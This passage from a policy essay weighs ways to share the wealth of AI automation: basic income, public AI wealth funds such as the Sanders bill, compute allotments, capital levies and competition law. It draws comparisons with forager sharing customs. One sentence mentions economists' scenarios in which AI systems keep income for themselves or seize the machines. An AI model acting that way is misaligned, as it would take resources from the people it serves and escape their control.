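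How much tax a government needs also depends on what it promises. Jackson and Kanik modeled an economy in which AI replaces some workers and raises the pay of those who build it. If the government only keeps the replaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax on AI builders first rises and then falls, because maintaining that standard costs a shrinking share of a growing economy. If it wants everyone to gain equally, the tax has to keep rising because the wage gap keeps widening. Voters might accept the first promise more easily, although the replaced workers would keep falling further behind.

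The strongest objection to basic income is that people would depend on payments they had little power to protect. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, argue that governments will probably introduce it only after wages have collapsed, when owners are strong enough to avoid the tax and recipients are too weak to insist on it. Owners could also shrink recipients' share of output without cutting the payment. If it started at $18,000 and lobbyists kept it there while output per person doubled twice, it would fall from 20% of output per person to 5%.

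Huang and Manning concede that a basic income introduced early enough could help people acquire skills and technology before they needed them. They mainly recommend "predistribution", which means acting before inequality grows to spread ownership of whatever produces income.

### Common access to the source

In an automated economy, the closest equivalent to the Hadza's open land would be a stake in the machines, but few people have a large one. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares.

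*Redistributive Policies*, by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, compares sharing ownership with sharing income. The three economists treat output as the product of two things, physical capital (including chips and robots) and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Each is of little use without the other. How much sharing a country needs then depends on what AI can do:

1. If AI remains a tool that needs a human user, human thinking stays scarce and people continue to earn a large part of income. AI raises inequality for a while, but inequality then falls back towards its old level.
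2. If AI can do only some of the essential tasks by itself, people move to the others. As the automated tasks become cheap, more spending goes to the work that still needs people, and wages recover. Inequality may stay high for longer before it declines.
3. Under full automation, human thinking no longer limits output. AI software can run on as many machines as there are, so machines become the scarce ingredient, and their owners' share of income approaches 100%.

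In two further scenarios, AI systems keep the income for themselves or seize the machines. No tax or fund would help in either case, so the three economists assume that people avoid both.

The first two scenarios are reasons not to redesign the whole economy for full automation before it is clearly coming. But in the second, wages may take decades to recover, which is too long for a fifty-year-old worker to wait.

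In the third scenario, sharing ownership and sharing income can produce the same payments at first. Suppose that, instead of the 25% levy, the public owns a quarter of the capital in the ten-person example. The dividends come to $180,000, which again gives everyone $18,000 and leaves the big owner with $558,000. The two approaches differ in later years, because officials have to find and tax an owner's income every year, while a shareholder receives the dividend along with all the others. If profits double, a shareholder's dividend can double too, without a vote on whether to raise a fixed payment.

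| Proposal | Who owns the machines | Effect on income gaps in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in capital for everyone | Partly the public | Narrows them |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out equally | Private owners | Narrows them |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, paid out equally | Private owners | Narrows them |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out equally | Private owners | Narrows them less |
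| Token tax, paid out equally | Private owners | Almost none |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes permits for building chips and robots. Governments would cap the number that companies may build, auction permits up to the cap and pay the revenue out as a citizen's dividend. Companies would find this harder to avoid than a tax, because they would have to pay before they could build.

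The token tax comes last because the model predicts that software's share of income will fall towards zero. That prediction assumes that the price of AI roughly follows what it adds to output. *Redistributive Policies* leaves out market power, but a company with the only AI system of its quality could keep charging far more than the system costs to run. A token tax might therefore be useful for longer than the ranking suggests.

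The case for ownership is also incomplete, as Alaska shows. The state owns a fund that has grown for decades, yet legislators have cut the dividend. Ownership has a much greater advantage if each person holds the shares in their own name. But then, as the three economists note, selling them would have to be banned. A stake paying $18,000 a year at a 5% return is worth $360,000, and someone in debt would be tempted to sell it for much less. Within a generation a few buyers could own most of the stakes again. Hadza men always had the right to hunt partly because they could not sell it.

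### Half of the companies, or a twentieth

The largest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026) would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay a 5% dividend. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

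The $18,000 in the earlier sum is almost eighteen times as much. At a 5% return, paying it to every American would take a fund of about $120 trillion. Even a fund that owned half of the leading AI companies would not come close at mid-2026 prices, so a fund that replaced wages would have to own a large part of the whole economy, or AI companies would have to become many times more valuable. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund allows for broader ownership, since it would invest both in AI companies and in the firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens.

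OpenAI did not specify where the fund's first money would come from. Gardels cites an earlier suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that companies above a certain size should pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If they handed over existing shares and the fund kept them, it would own a quarter of each company after ten years and half after twenty. Investors would have time to adjust before the fund reached Sanders's target, but the policy could also be repealed during those twenty years.

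*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump has spoken of making the public partners in the AI revolution. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no law provided a way for the public to acquire shares in AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). The next month, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about a 5% stake, much smaller than the 50% Sanders wanted. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and a 5% return on it would give each American about $6 a year.

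In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines as well as share the wealth. The idea is also popular in the United States. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports a poll in which most Americans agreed that AI firms should hand over half their stock.

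Opponents have several good points. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies differ from the industries behind funds such as Norway's. Norway could tax oil at 78%, the rate Huang and Manning give, because companies had to come to its seabed to get the oil, whereas a data centre can go elsewhere. Oil also sold for more than it cost to pump, but Zuckerman suggests, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake partly because they are struggling to make a profit, and partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

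Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the loss if their value fell. That is true in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for the stock. But people who had come to rely on the dividend would lose income, perhaps in the same year many of them lost their jobs. The government would also have a reason to protect the companies it was supposed to regulate, because voters would notice if a safety rule cut profits by a tenth and their $1,000 dividend fell by $100.

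It is also unclear how seriously OpenAI means its plan. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admits in the document that the gains could end up with a few "firms like OpenAI". But Tech Policy Press compares the plan with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and set up a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto that bill, and he did. The company says its proposals are meant to start a conversation, and it had received more than 400 responses by June, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

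### An allotment of computing power

In remarks reported by TechSpot, Sam Altman imagined that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. According to Weeks, Altman said in 2026 that a fixed cash payment would not be enough and favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". Huang and Manning suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen.

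An allotment of computing would suit someone who wants to run a small business with AI agents. Most people would probably sell theirs because they need food and rent first, so it would become a cash payment that changed with the price of computing. Suppose each person gets 100 hours a month, which sell for $100. The same hours would sell for $50 if better chips halved the price, or $200 if a shortage doubled it. The allotment would protect people against being unable to afford AI, but not against being unable to pay the rent, so it makes more sense as an addition to cash than as a replacement.

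An allotment of computing power gives people less independence than access to land gave foragers. The Kalahari needed no operator, but a company has to run the computers and could refuse service, charge fees or slow down some users. An allotment would need legal protection like that of a household's electricity supply.

### People in other countries

The Sanders bill would pay Americans, although AI companies sell worldwide and have trained their models on writing from around the world. Shared among eight billion people, the fund's $350 billion a year would come to about $44 each. That would be a small gain for an American but a noticeable one for someone living on two or three dollars a day.

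Countries without AI companies or many data centres have little to tax. *Redistributive Policies* points out that if foreigners own the machines, the profits leave the country, which can make its people both more equal and poorer. One remedy the survey mentions is to base each company's contribution on where it makes its sales. Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion in profit and makes 2% of its sales in a country of 50 million people. A 25% levy on that country's 2% share of the profit would raise $500 million, or $10 a person, which is fairer than nothing but would not replace anyone's wages.

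Huang and Manning fear that poorer countries could become permanently dependent, in what they call "a new global feudalism". They propose lower AI prices in poor regions and international funds for electricity, internet connections and computing. These would help people use AI, but the providers could withdraw them.

No institution can make one country pay another's citizens, who cannot vote there. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's plan deals mostly with the United States but says that the solutions must ultimately be global. Every rich country has a reason to agree and then wait for the others to act. Taxing mobile capital also requires countries to cooperate. A minimum tax agreed by the few countries that host most of the machines would be easier to achieve than a world basic income, but those countries might keep the money.

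### Checks on dominance

Foragers could mock, desert or kill a man who tried to rule them. Competition law gives people a little of the same protection on a large scale, by preventing a company from becoming the only source of something they need.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, if the government caps an AI monopoly's price at the competitive level or taxes away its whole profit, output is larger, and even the highly paid AI builders are better off after paying to compensate other workers. If the government can tax only part of the profit, the profits are at first too small to compensate the workers AI replaces, and they cover the cost only later. The first people to lose their wages would then need money from another source.

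However, competition does not spread ownership. If ten companies replaced a single company but the same investors held shares in all ten, prices would fall but people without shares would still have none. It is also hard to keep many companies in business when training a leading model costs so much that only a few can afford it. And under full automation, the owners of chips, robots and power stations might matter more than the developers of software, so a regulator who looked only at AI models could miss the more important market.

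Sanders would have a seven-person commission hold the fund's voting shares and use them to block decisions that harmed the public. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public got its stake in the AI part. If all shares carried equal votes, holding exactly half would let the commission block any decision, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

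The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises a worry about political control. The president would nominate the seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so a president whose party controlled Congress might be able to choose loyal members. Ju/'hoan bands had no comparable office for anyone to take over. Letting each citizen vote their own shares would spread the power more widely, though most small shareholders never vote. It might be safer for the fund only to collect dividends, and for agencies that earn nothing from the companies to regulate them.

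Amodei worries more about who controls the machines than about who profits from them, because AI could help a government or another group seize power suddenly. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders, legislation and the control of senior human officers. In the same essay, he calls for outside tests of powerful models and would let the government block dangerous ones, but only for four listed risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

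These limits seem sensible, and Anthropic is willing to accept some of them for its own products. But each needs an enforcer, whom the powerful might win over. Foragers had no separate enforcers. Large societies can only divide the job among courts, legislatures, regulators and voters, and hope that nobody controls them all.

### Competing for status

Machines could produce enough food and clothing for everyone, but positional goods, such as a house in the front row by the lake, would remain scarce. The potlatch suggests that plenty can even intensify competition for such goods, since rivals who have enough to eat can spare candlefish oil to burn.

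A tax can make competition for scarce goods cheaper without ending it. Suppose two families want the last house by the lake, and one can spend $1 million and the other $800,000. The richer family gets it by paying slightly over $800,000. If a tax takes a fifth of what each family can spend, they have $800,000 and $640,000 left, and the richer family still gets the house, now for slightly over $640,000. The families' ranking is unchanged, and the government has money for other things. By comparison, a tax that stopped the same families from buying food would do them harm.

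The economist Robert Frank has long argued for a progressive consumption tax on these grounds. Each household would pay tax on its income minus its savings, at rates that rose with the amount it spent. *Redistributive Policies* mentions the idea as a way to stop consumption taxes from falling most heavily on the poor. In an automated economy, however, an owner who lived modestly and bought more machines would pay almost nothing. Over time such owners would hold more and more of the capital, which would give them more power than luxury spending would. The consumption tax would therefore have to accompany a tax on capital.

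Norms can work where the people who compete also depend on each other's opinion. School uniforms stop children from competing over clothes because the rule applies to everyone at once. Insulting the meat worked on a Ju/'hoan hunter because he had to live with the people who did it, but an unpopular owner can move away or pay for the company of admirers. Online mockery reaches the rich, but it also reaches a teenager who has just won a prize, and the best mockers may become famous.

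A more promising idea is to have many status ladders. If a thousand people compete on one ladder, only one is at the top, but if they form a hundred clubs of ten, for gardening, chess, singing and so on, a hundred people are at the top of something. The Ju/'hoansi had something like this, since an adult who brought in little food might be valued for looking after children or knowing useful things.

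Having many status ladders helps only if they stay separate. If everyone agrees that singers rank above gardeners, the best gardener is still below them. Online, the best singer in a village can also compare herself with the best in the world, which may be one reason influence became so concentrated in Morgan and colleagues' simulation when distance stopped mattering. Governments probably can't create people's loyalties, but they can pay for the halls, workshops and sports grounds where local groups meet, and shorter working hours would give people time to use them. Amodei similarly considers purpose in general more important than money, but something society has to work out for itself.

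Trying to suppress every form of competition is not worthwhile. Foragers mostly let a good hunter enjoy his reputation as long as he gave no orders. A rich country might likewise let people compete over gardens and chess, and concentrate on cases where money buys political power or where people compete for scarce things they need, such as housing. Building more homes and taxing land would do more to keep rents from using up a basic income than trying to make people less envious.

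### The surfer and the owner

The best-known moral objection to basic income is that it would let people who choose not to work live off other people's labour. The American philosopher John Rawls preferred widespread ownership of productive property to the welfare state, and Huang and Manning build on that idea. But in 1988 Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. He proposed counting leisure as a benefit. On this view, someone who chooses not to work already has about eight more free hours a day than a worker, so the public doesn't also owe that person an income.

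In 1991 the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied with a story about two people, Crazy and Lazy, who have equal plots of land. Crazy wants to work long hours and could use more land, while Lazy wants very little. Suppose each plot yields 100 when Crazy works on it. If Crazy rents Lazy's plot for 30, Crazy produces 200 and keeps 170, while Lazy surfs and lives on the 30. Lazy isn't exploiting Crazy, because Lazy has given up his plot and Crazy is 70 better off. Van Parijs thought that good jobs in a modern economy resemble the land. There are too few of them, they pay more than is needed to fill them, and the people who hold them are using opportunities that others want, so they owe the others something.

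The reply is convincing about land and inherited wealth, which nobody alive created, but less convincing about jobs. A surfer who has never wanted to be a surgeon does not obviously give up anything when somebody else becomes one, and the surgeon still has to get up at night to operate.

Full automation removes most of the objection to feeding people who choose not to work, because their food no longer depends on anyone else's labour. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that work should end first for people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Forcing them to work, as some welfare systems do, takes up their time for almost no gain. People who like the structure or purpose of a job could keep working without pay. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for encouraging work only if it benefits others, for example by keeping a society stable, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. Even then,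 they suspect there will be better ways to provide these benefits.

Under partial automation, the objection still partly holds. If a hospital still needs human night nurses, a nurse may reasonably resent paying for a healthy neighbour to surf. But most of the money in the earlier sum would come from capital, so the nurse need not pay for it. And if a basic income lets people refuse unpleasant jobs, employers will have to offer better pay or conditions to fill them. Korinek and Juelfs count this as an advantage, and night nurses would benefit from it.

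When machines produce the common supply, the main free-rider problem is owners who avoid paying in. Suppose an owner with $10 million a year in capital income moves it out of reach of a 25% levy. The fund loses $2.5 million a year, enough to pay $18,000 each to about 139 people. Someone who surfs instead of working costs the fund only his own $18,000. The owner still relies on the country's courts, roads and police, and perhaps on publicly funded research. Huang and Manning say taxpayers funded much of the early American work on AI.

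Owners can argue that they paid for the machines and took the risk, and that without them there would be nothing to share. That is a good reason to keep the levy low enough that people still build machines, and an owner who pays what the law requires is not a free rider. But it does not excuse owners who hide income. The Ju/'hoansi would probably have agreed, since they complained far more often about people who withheld or hoarded than about people who did little work.

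### Five mechanisms compared

| Forager mechanism | Condition it needed | Large-scale substitute | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is present can claim some of the meat | People see the meat and can press its holder | Basic income or AI dividend, paid from a levy on capital | A government can cut it once recipients have lost their bargaining power |
| Nobody can keep others off the land | The source of food is spread out and hard to guard | Public fund, personal shares that nobody can sell, or an allotment of computing power | Whoever runs the fund or the machines can restrict access |
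| The group restrains would-be rulers | Everyone is armed, can leave and can agree with others to act | Competition law, elections, courts, and limits on automated weapons | The powerful may win over the enforcers |
| Neighbours belittle success | The successful person needs their good opinion | Progressive consumption tax and many separate status ladders | Rich people can save their wealth, and can choose whose opinion matters to them |
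| Low producers still eat | Most able people contribute, and the idle may be useful in other ways | Payment without a work test | Owners can hide income or move it abroad |
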